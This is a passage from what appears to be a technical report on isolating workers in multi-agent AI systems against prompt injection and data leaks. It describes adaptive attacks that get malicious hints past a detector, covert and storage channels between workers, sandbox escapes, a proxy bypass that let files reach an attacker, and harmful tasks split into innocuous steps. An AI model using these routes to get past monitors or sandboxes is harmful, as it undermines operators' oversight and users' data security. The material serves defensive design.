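The bug-fixing figures come from a later revision of the paper. Jacob and colleagues used only one attack text for each job. That would be a weak test of a filter, but the wording matters less here because a worker that can return only a number cannot return a sentence, whatever the attack text says. The zeros mainly confirm that the software enforced the types.

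Typed replies barely reduced success in shopping and scheduling, where the next decision needs only a few numbers or times. In the third job, fixing bugs, they reduced the number of successful fixes by about a third, because bug reports explain problems in ways that a list of categories doesn't capture. Designing the fields for that job also took a lot of trial and error.

Jacob and colleagues exclude false data from their guarantee, so a malicious bug report could still make the privileged agent waste effort on code that has no bug. In the scheduling design, the meeting description ends up in the user's calendar, which the privileged agent can read. An instruction hidden in the description could reach that agent during a later request, unless the software hides descriptions from it.

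### Do short hints give a guarantee?

Twin Agent, by Hu and colleagues, allows free text but keeps it very short. The agent that reads untrusted text also follows what the acting agent has done so far, so it can leave out what the acting agent already knows. At each step it may send a hint about what to do next, limited to 100 characters in most tests and 200 in AgentDojo. The software cuts or blocks longer hints. A language model then checks each hint for signs of an attack, and the acting agent has a standing reminder to treat hints as background information.

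Hu and colleagues compared this with undefended agents and, in some tests, with other defenses.

| Tasks and model | Defense | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | None | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents, no communication | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
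| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | None | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer records and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The hints recovered all the bug fixes that complete separation had lost. In AgentDojo, results on the messaging tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains in the other three groups made up for this in the average. CaMeL's result would have been a little better with its usual number of retries, which Hu and colleagues reduced to save computing time.

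The security of this design depends on attackers not being able to easily find a text that fits in a hint, gets past the detector and persuades the acting agent. A harmful command can fit in 100 characters. Hu and colleagues tested their design with an attack made for it. An automated search generated 20 malicious hints, and text planted in a bug report told the reading agent to copy one of them. The reading agent always did so. At least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 runs, and in 11 of those the acting agent did what the attacker wanted, so the attack succeeded in 4.7% of all runs.

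They then repeated the 11 runs five times each, and no attack succeeded, so they conclude that the failures were largely due to chance. A project where anyone can file bug reports is still at risk, because an attacker can keep trying. The search also tuned its hints against a single step because tuning them over a whole run would have cost too much, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

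In tests, Twin Agent's short hints made attacks less successful, but Hu and colleagues say that it "provides no formal guarantees". When they varied the limit on hint length between 50 and 200 characters, longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more successful. Typed values guarantee that no new instruction gets through, if the software enforces the types correctly, but they lowered the agent's success rate on similar bugs by 23 points. A team that reviews every code change before using it might accept the hints, but a small chance of obeying a stranger is much harder to justify for an agent that can make payments.

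### Replies for the firm's four workers

| Worker | What the coordinator reads | What travels by reference | Harm a false reply could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | For each item: found or not, a price within a set range, a currency from a list | Product descriptions, terms of sale | The firm accepts a bad quote |
| Inbox reader | A message number, the kind of message from a fixed list, quoted prices | Summaries, the sender's own words | The coordinator misses a message or compares the wrong price |
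| Records worker | A record number, amounts, dates | Bank details, notes, anything customers typed | The coordinator uses the wrong supplier's history |
| Mail sender | Sent, refused or failed | Error messages from other mail servers | An employee believes that a message went out |

The quote comparison needs no free text, because the coordinator only has to compare three prices for each item. Ordinary code can also hold back a price far from last year's until an employee reviews it.

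References also protect private data. If the records worker returns the customer list as "list 3", the names never enter the coordinator's context, so it cannot copy them into another worker's task. The coordinator could still tell the mail sender to send list 3, so the firm needs a policy like CaMeL's on who may receive it.

Error messages need as much care as other replies, since Triedman and colleagues hijacked whole systems with fake ones. The mail sender should report a failure as one of a few fixed codes. It also receives text that the coordinator has never read, and if it is a language model, it might follow instructions in that text. Multi-CaMeL's separate values would prevent this. A simpler solution would be for the firm to replace the mail sender with ordinary code, since it only has to put a text and an address into a message.

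An employee can get a summary of an email without the coordinator reading the summary. The inbox reader writes it as free text, because no fixed list could cover what people write, and ordinary code stores it as summary 7. The coordinator composes an answer that uses that label in place of the summary. The software then fills in the text on the employee's screen, without links or images and with a note that it comes from an outside message. The software must keep the label in the coordinator's record of the conversation. If it saved the completed answer there, the coordinator would read the attacker's text when the employee asked the next question.

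A follow-up such as "do what she asks" is harder to handle, because the coordinator has to know what the sender wants. The inbox reader could choose from a list of common requests, such as resending an invoice or confirming a delivery date, with "other" as the last option. If it chose "other", the employee would have to say in their own words what to do. If the employee pasted the sender's words into the request, the coordinator would treat them as trusted text, a risk that Willison also points out.

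Drafting a reply to an email raises a similar problem. The inbox reader can write the draft and the mail sender can send it without the coordinator reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the draft may still contain hidden private data, or instructions aimed at its recipient. The firm can limit the private data a draft could contain by giving the inbox reader only the messages it needs for that reply, and an employee should read the draft before it is sent.

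## Closing the hidden paths between workers

Typed replies limit what a compromised worker can tell the coordinator, but workers can bypass the coordinator through a shared resource, such as a folder where one leaves text for another to open. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. The article discusses *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation group METR.

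### How a shared folder restores the mesh

A shared resource connects two workers if one can change it and the other can read it. The designer can add each connection as an arrow in the graph of agents. If all four of the firm's workers can read and write one folder, the folder adds the same 12 one-way channels as a mesh. If only one worker can write to it and the others can read it, it adds three. If no worker can write to it, it adds none, so all four could share a read-only price list.

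A worker may also trust another worker's file more than it should. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, warns against trusting a subagent's reply more than raw tool output just because it comes from the same system. The same warning applies to a note the inbox reader finds in the shared folder.

### Lampson's confinement problem

A shared folder is easy to find, but other paths are less obvious. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) looked for ways a confined program could still leak data. A confined program, like the firm's inbox reader, may use data but not pass it on. He imagined a customer giving confidential data to a program whose owner may want it. Lampson points out that wrong results give the customer evidence of a fault, while a leak usually leaves no sign.

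He sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- Storage is anything the service can change and an outside program can read, either now or later. The shared folder belongs here.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the service has to produce. Lampson's example is its bill, because the amount could encode information. A worker's reply is the firm's equivalent.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information. For example, a service can vary how hard it works the computer, and another program can notice the changes in speed.

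Storage can be hard to recognize. In one of Lampson's examples, the operating system prevents a program from writing to a file while another program is reading it. The program trying to write can therefore tell whether the file is in use, so the reading program can signal to it without writing anything.

Shared storage is the more urgent problem for the firm because text in a shared file can take over a healthy worker that reads it. A change in the computer's speed contains no text, so it can only carry data to a program already monitoring for it. To get private mail out through speed changes, an attacker would have to control both the inbox reader and a worker with outside access.

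Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, which means a confined program may not call any other program. He calls this impractical, because even ordinary file operations involve the operating system. His alternative allows such calls if the other program is trusted or also confined. If the inbox reader uses a search tool, for example, the firm has to trust that tool or restrict it too. A confined program also must not keep any memory between calls, or it could collect data during one call and hand it over later.

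Lampson proposes that the customer decide what goes into legitimate and covert channels and that the operating system enforce this, for example by slowing the program down. Enforcement can take a lot of computing resources, so a customer who accepts some leakage can instead limit how much information a covert channel carries. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner reached a similar conclusion in 1975. He thought designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little effect on efficiency, but closing covert channels would slow a system unreasonably.

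The firm can estimate how much a channel could leak. The five yes-or-no questions about a supplier's page have only 13 consistent replies, so each reply carries at most log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. For a covert channel, suppose for illustration that two workers on one computer can signal one bit per second by changing its speed. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so it would leak in under a minute, while a one-megabyte customer list would take about three months. If the firm deletes each worker after five minutes, one task can leak at most 300 bits, or about 37 characters. This protects the list, but to protect the card number the firm would have to put the workers on separate machines.

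### What enforces the separation

| Barrier | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in a prompt | The worker's instructions forbid opening other workers' files | An injection persuades the worker to ignore the rule |
| Setting in the agent software | The worker has no tool for sending messages | Another tool, such as a command line, has the same effect |
| Operating-system rule | The worker's account cannot open the folder | Someone sets it up wrongly, or the operating system has a bug |
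| Separate machine | The worker has its own disk and operating system | A shared login, service or website still connects it to others |

Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, part of the manual for its hosted agent service, states the problem with prompt rules: "Model behavior is not a security control." *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of tests of several agents by the red team at the chip maker NVIDIA, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The most common attempt at a defense was to instruct the agent to avoid risky behavior, sometimes with a second model as a check. The team could reliably defeat both. Restrictions on outgoing connections worked better because they forced the team to do everything through the agent, which made the team's attacks slower and less reliable.

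Settings in the agent software apply whether or not the model cooperates. Anthropic explains in its developer guide to subagents that a worker's session includes only the tools on that worker's list.

However, these settings don't cover everything. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that agent software can check a command before it runs, but cannot see or control what the resulting program does. Operating-system rules, by contrast, apply to every program in the sandbox, however it started.

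Anthropic says that each teammate's mailbox in a Claude Code agent team is an ordinary file in the user's home folder. A worker without a messaging tool might therefore still be able to leave a message if it can write to that folder. An operating-system rule can block access to the folder.

Containers, a common form of sandbox, share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A bug in the kernel could let a worker escape the sandbox. NVIDIA therefore recommends giving the sandbox its own kernel where possible, for example by running it in a virtual machine.

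### Checking each shared resource

| Shared resource | What can pass between workers | Barrier | How a reviewer confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | Files that one worker saves and another opens | A separate disk for each worker, with read-only access to common files | Save a marked file as one worker and look for it as the others |
| Memory store | Notes that later tasks load | A separate store for each worker, read-only where possible | Try to write to each read-only store |
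| Cache | Saved pages and results; also whether an item is already there, because that makes the answer faster | A separate cache for each worker | Request an unusual item as one worker, then see whether another gets the saved copy |
| Credential | Anything in the account it opens | A different, narrow credential for each worker | Try each worker's credential on the other workers' data |
| Tool server | Anything the server remembers between calls | A separate copy of the server for each worker | Store a harmless value through one worker and ask for it through another |
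| Code repository | Code, comments and settings files | A separate copy for each worker, with a review before changes reach the others | Try to change the main copy without a review |
| Website | Anything one worker can post and another can read | A short list of permitted addresses for each worker | Try to reach other addresses from inside each worker |

A planted note in a memory store outlasts the task because agents reload it each time they start. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post from a software-security nonprofit, describes how routine work on a downloaded project put an attacker's instructions into an agent's memory, where they influenced later sessions and other projects.

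In Anthropic's hosted service, sessions can write to an attached memory store by default, and changes reach every session that shares it, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. If a developer makes the store read-only, the file system blocks writes. The service also records every change and the session that made it, which helps a reviewer trace a false note. The service may delete older versions of the memories after 30 days, so the firm would need to export them to keep a longer history.

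A worker can leak a credential it can read, even if its network access is blocked. NVIDIA's red team found access tokens in files, command histories and other places that agents could reach. When the team couldn't send the tokens out over the network, it often got the agent to reveal them in its chat replies. The team therefore recommends keeping secrets out of the worker's environment as well as its context window.

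Settings files in code repositories are particularly dangerous because other programs may run commands written in them. NVIDIA recommends blocking agents from changing these files, even inside their own working folders. Claude Code had a related flaw that let a downloaded project run code immediately, because it acted on the project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Outsiders reported three forms of this flaw between mid-2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it by making the program wait for the user's agreement.

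A tool server can also change after it passes review. Anthropic points out that a developer can inspect a locally installed tool and keep the same version, while the operator of a remote one can change its behavior at any time. The reviewer should therefore recheck remote servers.

### What Claude Managed Agents keeps apart

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. In *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the post that launched the service's multi-agent feature, Anthropic described specialists working in parallel "on a shared filesystem". They still share one under the settings Anthropic introduced in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, agents in one session have separate conversation histories but share a sandbox, its files and the session's stored credentials. A developer who wants more separation can give each worker its own session.

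| | Workers in one session | Each worker in its own session |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Separate | Separate |
| Files | Shared | Separate |
| Stored credentials | All workers get the session's credentials | Each worker gets only what the developer attaches |
| Memory stores | Shared | Shared only if the developer attaches the same store |
| Network rules | Shared | Can differ, if the sessions use different environments |

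Developers can still choose tool servers for each worker within a session. In Anthropic's example, only the research worker has the GitHub server, so the lead agent can't use that server, even though the GitHub credential applies to the whole session. But the October settings also let the lead agent define new workers, which get all of its tools and servers. This option is on by default, even when a developer moves an existing coordinator to the new settings. If the coordinator has no tools, the workers it defines have none either, but they would be missing from the firm's approved list.

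Workers in one session also remember their earlier tasks, so they do not meet Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory. The firm can avoid both this and the shared folder by running each task in its own new session. But the built-in delegation works only within a session, so the firm would have to write its own code to carry tasks and replies between sessions.

According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, network access is unrestricted by default in environments that developers create through the programming interface, and limited in sandboxes from Claude Studio. A limited sandbox can reach no outside hosts until the developer permits some. Anthropic says that any host a developer permits for the web search tool also becomes available to other programs in the sandbox. The option for installing software packages allows access to a longer list of hosts, which includes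 GitHub and which Anthropic can change.

Pluto Security's *securing claude managed agents* describes several attempts to get around the limited mode, all of which failed. It also reports that the sandbox may be able to reach some Anthropic infrastructure that is not on the developer's list. The reviewer should therefore test the actual connections as well as read the settings.

A test can also show how a sandbox behaves when its documentation is unclear. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* lists network isolation as "Disabled by default", but tells developers to list the permitted addresses if an agent needs the internet. A new sandbox could therefore start with open internet access or with none.

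### Keeping the coordinator away from the workers' machines

The coordinator's software needs a barrier too, in addition to those between workers. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source systems that use agents to test networks for weaknesses. Posing as a hostile target, they broke out to the operator's machine in some form in 10 of the 12. Three of the systems had no sandbox.

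In this paper, the worker is the environment that runs commands. The orchestrator is the software that runs the model, holds the secrets and sends the worker its commands, so the advice applies to the software around the firm's coordinator. Pasquini and colleagues assume that an attacker will eventually control the worker, and design everything else on that basis:

- The worker holds no secrets. If a tool needs a key, its requests go through the orchestrator, which adds the key.
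- The orchestrator runs in a separate container or directly on the host, on a different part of the network. It accepts only the connections it needs.
- The two share no folders. Files move through one transfer function into an isolated folder, where software or a person can inspect them.
- The orchestrator runs as few tools as possible and leaves the computing to the worker.
- All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the worker. Neither the worker nor the model can change the proxy's list of permitted addresses.

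This gives the firm another reason to keep its coordinator free of tools. A tool that runs on the same machine as the coordinator's software could let an attacker reach the secrets there. Pasquini and colleagues warn that even a tool that only saves a report could overwrite other files if it doesn't check the file name.

Some jobs need special operating-system powers, and granting them weakens the sandbox. Pasquini and colleagues propose putting those jobs in a separate worker that offers only a few fixed functions and cannot run code the model writes. All other jobs would run in a worker without special powers.

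Pasquini and colleagues see little need for detailed rules on commands and files inside the worker, because it holds nothing sensitive and the system resets it after each job. NVIDIA treats blocking file changes outside the working folder as mandatory, because it is mainly discussing coding agents on a developer's own computer, where a changed file can affect other programs and remain after the task ends. If the firm deletes its workers after each task, it can follow Pasquini and colleagues.

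In their design, a compromised worker can still do harm within the network rules, and they know of no reliable automatic check for poisoned memory. They recommend sharing as little memory as possible between jobs, because people could not review every memory write. They based the design on the failures they found, but do not report attacking a finished version.

### Anthropic's own failures

Anthropic also recommends limiting the environment first and steering the model second. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

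The model did much worse when the harmful request came from a user. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt to send login credentials to an outside address. The attack worked in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from Claude's own user, nothing marked it as an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections work in such a case.

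Those limits have also failed. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outsider reported that instructions in a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy checked only the address, so it let the files through.

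Anthropic now treats an approved address as permission to do everything the service there allows. The repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. The firm has to consider everything a service allows whenever two workers can reach it. If both can store and read data in the same account, they can pass data to each other as they would through a shared folder.

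The established components, such as the software that runs the virtual machine, held up, but the proxy that Anthropic wrote itself failed. Anthropic advises other developers to be wary of custom components. The firm should therefore use standard sandboxes and proxies where it can, and review most carefully the code it writes to connect them.

Isolation can also make a reviewer's work harder. Companies' security software on employees' computers cannot monitor what happens inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this does not replace live monitoring.

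### Paths through the firm's own business

Even if each worker has its own machine, credentials and network rules, workers can still reach each other through the firm's ordinary business. The mail sender could write to the firm's address, and the inbox reader would open the message. The web reader could send text through the customer form on the firm's website, and the records worker would read it. The web reader only fetches pages, but Anthropic points out that fetching an address can change data on some sites.

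The firm can close both paths with ordinary code. The mail sender can reject messages to the firm's own addresses, and the web reader's proxy can block the firm's own website.

The records database is harder to separate. If the firm uses one worker to look up records and another to change them, both need the same database, and the second could leave text for the first in a notes field. The firm can let the second worker change only fields that accept a set type of data, such as amounts and dates, and have an employee enter any notes.

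## Weighing what isolation costs

A worker that knows only its own task cannot leak the rest of the job, but it also cannot tell what the job is for. Suppose someone with a stolen login asks the firm's assistant to write to every customer with an unpaid invoice and announce a new bank account. The coordinator asks the records worker for a list of unpaid invoices and gives the mail sender some messages to send. Each task looks like ordinary office work. A single agent would have the whole request in its context and might refuse.

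### Harmful requests split into harmless steps

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* measures how the layout affects this risk. The attacker in its tests is the user, who asks the system for something harmful. The results therefore don't show what an attacker could do with a compromised worker.

The researchers gave a single agent and systems of several agents the same 100 browser tasks such as phishing and fraud, 160 requests to write malware, and 44 tasks that misused a desktop computer. In the star for browser tasks, one worker could click, another could fill in forms, another could scroll and the last could open pages. Each call to a worker started a fresh context that held only the coordinator's instruction. None of the agents' prompts mentioned safety, so every refusal came from the model's training.

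The table shows the share of harmful tasks that systems running GPT-4o completed. The star, chain and mesh each had four specialist workers.

| Layout | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

On browser tasks, the star completed about three times as many harmful requests as the single agent. It also did slightly better on harmless requests (97.6% against 92.9%), so a test of ordinary performance would not have revealed the problem. The mesh completed only three fewer harmful requests than the single agent and was the worst of the four on harmless ones (81%).

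The chain was the most dangerous layout for code. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in that order. The researchers think later agents mistook a harmful design for an ordinary specification because this sequence resembles normal engineering work.

On desktop tasks, the star completed 4 of 44 harmful requests and the single agent completed 2, a difference that could easily be chance. Other small differences deserve the same caution. Language models judged the results, and the researchers corrected the errors they found. They then spot-checked a tenth of the remaining logs, found mistakes in 7% of those, and corrected them too. The logs they didn't check probably contain more.

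### Does missing context explain the result?

The researchers' main explanation is that splitting a task hides its harmful purpose from the workers. If so, giving the workers more context should lower the star's rate. But in a version of the test where every agent could see what all the others had done, including their reasoning, the rate rose from 31% to 33% on browser tasks and from 17.5% to 23.8% on code, and stayed at 9.1% on desktop tasks.

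The paper also records when each system refused. The single agent refused 75 of the 100 browser requests while planning. The star's coordinator read the same complete requests but refused only 45, and its workers refused two more. Most of the additional harm therefore came from requests that the coordinator accepted with full context.

The coordinator was much stricter with one general worker than with four specialists. With one worker, it refused 94 requests, and the system completed only 5. The paper's second explanation, that coordinators break requests into steps without judging whether they are safe, fits these numbers better. A coordinator with several specialists has more splitting to do, which may distract it from the purpose of the request. Missing context would then mainly explain why the workers so rarely caught what the coordinator let through.

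Workers were better at catching harmful code. The single agent refused 84.4% of the malware requests, while the star's coordinator refused 25.6% and its workers refused another 31.9%. A worker can probably tell more about the purpose of a task when it is told to write part of a malicious program than when it is told to click a button.

But the shared-memory test doesn't rule out the first explanation. The workers saw a history of actions and reasoning, which may be harder to interpret than one sentence saying what the user wants. The researchers did not test giving workers such a sentence.

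### Stopping a harmful request before it reaches the workers

The firm could have a separate model judge each request before the coordinator splits it. It would read only the user's words and answer yes or no, so planning could not interfere with its judgment. The paper did not test such a check. The check would also need a capable model, because even the single GPT-4o agent failed to refuse a quarter of the browser requests while planning. A patient user could still get around it by asking for the list of unpaid invoices one day and sending the messages the next.

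Telling workers the purpose of a task would give them a chance to refuse, but it would weaken their isolation. If the web reader is told why the firm wants a price, an attacker who controls the web reader learns this too. The workers would also depend on the coordinator's description of the purpose, and a coordinator that had failed to detect the harm in a request would probably describe it as innocent. If the firm has replaced its mail sender with ordinary code, that step has no model that could refuse. The firm could instead add a rule that holds any outgoing message with bank details until a second employee has read it.

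The evidence is strongest for using better-trained models. The browser systems completed at most 3% of harmful tasks with GPT-5.4 in any layout, and at most 7% with Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-5.4, the star layout also completed none of the malware requests. But the star raised the rate of harmful completions from 9% to 37% with Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 35% with Llama 70B.

The desktop tasks are an exception. GPT-5.4 completed 5 of the 44 harmful tasks as a single agent, 3 in a star with four specialists, and 7 in a star with one general worker. These differences are too small to rank the layouts, but a strong model still carried out some harmful requests in every layout.

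How much this matters to the firm depends on who can send requests. If only its employees can, a harmful request requires a dishonest employee or a stolen login. If the firm opened the assistant to customers, strangers could try harmful requests as often as they liked, and a check before the split would be worth adding.

### Tokens, time and instructions

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a star in everyday use, in which a lead agent plans the research, starts subagents that search in parallel, and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to identify the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by dividing the companies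 among subagents, while the single agent searched one at a time and failed.

The system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. At the same price per token, the system would cost nearly four times as much to run as a single agent. If that ratio applied to the firm and a single agent could compare a quote for 4 cents, the star would cost 15 cents per quote. The firm's tasks are much shorter than a research project, so its ratio may be lower.

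Some of the improvement probably came from the extra tokens rather than the layout. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. A firm that splits a job for security but keeps the same token budget should not expect a similar gain.

Running workers in parallel saves time. Anthropic started three to five subagents at once and let each use several tools at the same time, which cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. But the lead agent waits for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search can hold up the whole system. The lead agent also can't redirect subagents while they run.

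The firm would save less, because some of its tasks depend on others. Suppose the inbox reader takes 30 seconds, the web reader 90 and the records worker 20. Running them one after another takes 140 seconds. The web reader and the records worker can run at the same time, but both need the inbox reader's list of items first, so the star still takes 120 seconds.

Isolated workers also need good instructions because they cannot ask each other who is doing what. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent also sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question.

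Anthropic now has the lead agent give every subagent a goal, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. The lead agent's own instructions suggest using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, perhaps two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and possibly more than ten agents for complex research. The firm can avoid much of this work if its requests are similar enough for a developer to write the task forms in advance.

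### What workers lose when they cannot see each other's work

The best-known case against splitting a job is *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (2025) by Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Yan's example is a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. A coordinator asks one worker for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first worker misunderstands and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. The coordinator then has to combine two parts that don't fit.

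Giving both workers the original request would reduce the misunderstandings, but Yan argues that this isn't enough. In a real product, the request may come at the end of a long conversation, and the coordinator may have gathered important details from its tools before it split the job. Even if both workers interpret the task correctly, each has to make choices that the request doesn't cover. They might draw the bird and the background in different styles because neither can see the other's choices.

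He therefore recommends sharing the full history of each agent's work and, by default, ruling out designs that don't do this. This conflicts with isolation, because every worker would then receive any private data or attacker's text in that history.

The conflict matters less if workers only gather information. Yan gives the example of Claude Code, whose subagents at the time usually answered a question and left the coding to the main agent. The firm's web reader and inbox reader work the same way. The risk would be greater if one worker wrote to the supplier while another prepared the purchase order, because they might assume different delivery dates. The firm can prevent this by having the coordinator settle the date first and include it in both workers' instructions.

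*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* has some evidence that splitting one continuous activity between workers can hurt performance. GPT-5.4 completed 42% of harmless desktop tasks as a single agent, but 22% when a coordinator directed four workers that separately handled clicking, typing, key presses and scrolling. A coordinator with one worker that could do all four completed 44%, so the loss came from dividing the activity and not from adding a coordinator. When the four specialists could see each other's full history, they completed only 6%. Each figure comes from just 50 tasks, but the results suggest that more context doesn't always repair a bad division of work.

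### Cognition's revised position

Ten months later, Cognition was running several kinds of multi-agent system itself. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still advises against having several agents make changes in parallel, but reports success with systems in which one agent makes all the changes and others contribute advice, reviews or research.

In one of these, a second agent reviews the code that Devin writes. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, and Yan classes about 58% of them as severe. The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. Yan suggests two reasons. First, a model makes worse decisions as its context grows. The coding agent may have hours of work in its context, while the reviewer starts with only the change. Second, the reviewer doesn't know what the user asked for, so it may question an insecure design that the coding agent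 accepted because the user wanted it.

Separate contexts therefore improved the work in this case. The coding agent still has to sort through the reviewer's findings, because only its context shows which ones conflict with the user's wishes. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer with shared context, and his company sells both agents.

Devin can also act as a manager that divides a large project among other copies of Devin. This took more work than Cognition expected. Managers gave overly detailed orders about code they did not know well and assumed that their workers had all the information they had. Workers also did not tell the manager about discoveries that other workers needed. Yan attributes this to models not having been trained in settings where they had to pass on such messages.

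The firm's design mostly follows his advice. The coordinator makes the decisions, and only two of its four workers can change records or send anything. The firm can go further by never running those two at the same time.

### How mistakes grow in different layouts

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent layouts. The study ran 260 combinations of layout, model and test, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All layouts had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so a system with more agents had less computing for each agent.

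| Layout | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate workers whose replies nobody compares | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Star | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Mesh | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Star with some links between workers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column, which seems to favor the star strongly over the mesh, estimates from the agents' logs how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It does not count wrong answers. To compare failed tasks, Kim and colleagues divide each system's failure rate by the single agent's, and they report ratios of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table give a ratio of 1.18 for the separate workers and almost exactly 1 for the star and the mesh. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once they accounted for other differences between the systems.

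The star did reduce some kinds of mistake. Single agents left out information they needed in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for the star. Kim and colleagues credit the coordinator, which checked the workers' reasoning before combining their results. The separate workers had no such check and left out information about as often as single agents did.

The firm's coordinator would fall between these two layouts. It can compare prices, but if it receives only typed values, it cannot check how a worker got them. The firm would have to build checks into the software, such as having two workers read the same page.

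A coordinator can also spread a mistake that it fails to notice. The false claim that Xie and colleagues planted spread faster in the star than in the mesh. Kim and colleagues found lower error amplification in the star, but the two studies measured different things. A coordinator could produce either result, because its workers all benefit when it catches an error and all receive any error it accepts.

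### Why the type of job matters more than the layout

Averaged over all the tests, the multi-agent systems performed 0.3% worse than the single agent, but results on individual tests ranged from 80.8% better to 70% worse. The table shows the share of tasks completed in five of the six tests.

| Job | One agent | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
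| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

In the financial tasks, one worker could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the company's operations, and none needed the others' results to begin. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The star had one worker check the recipe and another check the inventory, although any of the agents could have checked both at once. Its agents then used much of their budget on messages.

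Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was their most reliable finding, and it held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the two tests they added later. Adding agents can also reduce performance below that threshold. In the sixth test, which involved working at a command line, the single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time and the star 27.8%.

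The threshold also applies only to the quality of the work. Even if a single agent compared quotes correctly 90% of the time, the firm could prefer a star because a single agent would hold all four powers.

The number of turns rises faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula *T* = 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724, where *n* is the number of agents and *T* the average number of turns. It gives about 36 turns for four agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, having more than three or four agents leaves each one too little for its own work. The formula averages over different layouts, and it would overestimate the number of turns in a star layout whose workers each do one short task and stop. Even so, the firm has a reason not to create a new worker for every tool.

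If the firm can afford a stronger model for only some of its agents, there is some evidence for giving it to the workers. In a web research test, strong workers with a weak coordinator did better than weak workers with a strong coordinator in all three model families. Naik and colleagues' work on data theft also supports strengthening the workers. Harmful requests from users are the exception, because the coordinator may be the only agent that reads the whole request.

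### The case for letting workers talk

Products have been moving toward more communication between workers. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes an earlier version of Claude Code whose subagents could report only to their parent. Named subagents can now message each other, as members of agent teams do.

Anthropic recommends teams for work in which agents benefit from each other's findings while they are still working. For example, a software change might affect what users see, the server behind it and the tests, with a different agent responsible for each. If the server agent renames a field, the other two need to know. If the agents could communicate only through a coordinator, those two would find out only after the server agent had reported back and the coordinator had given them new tasks.

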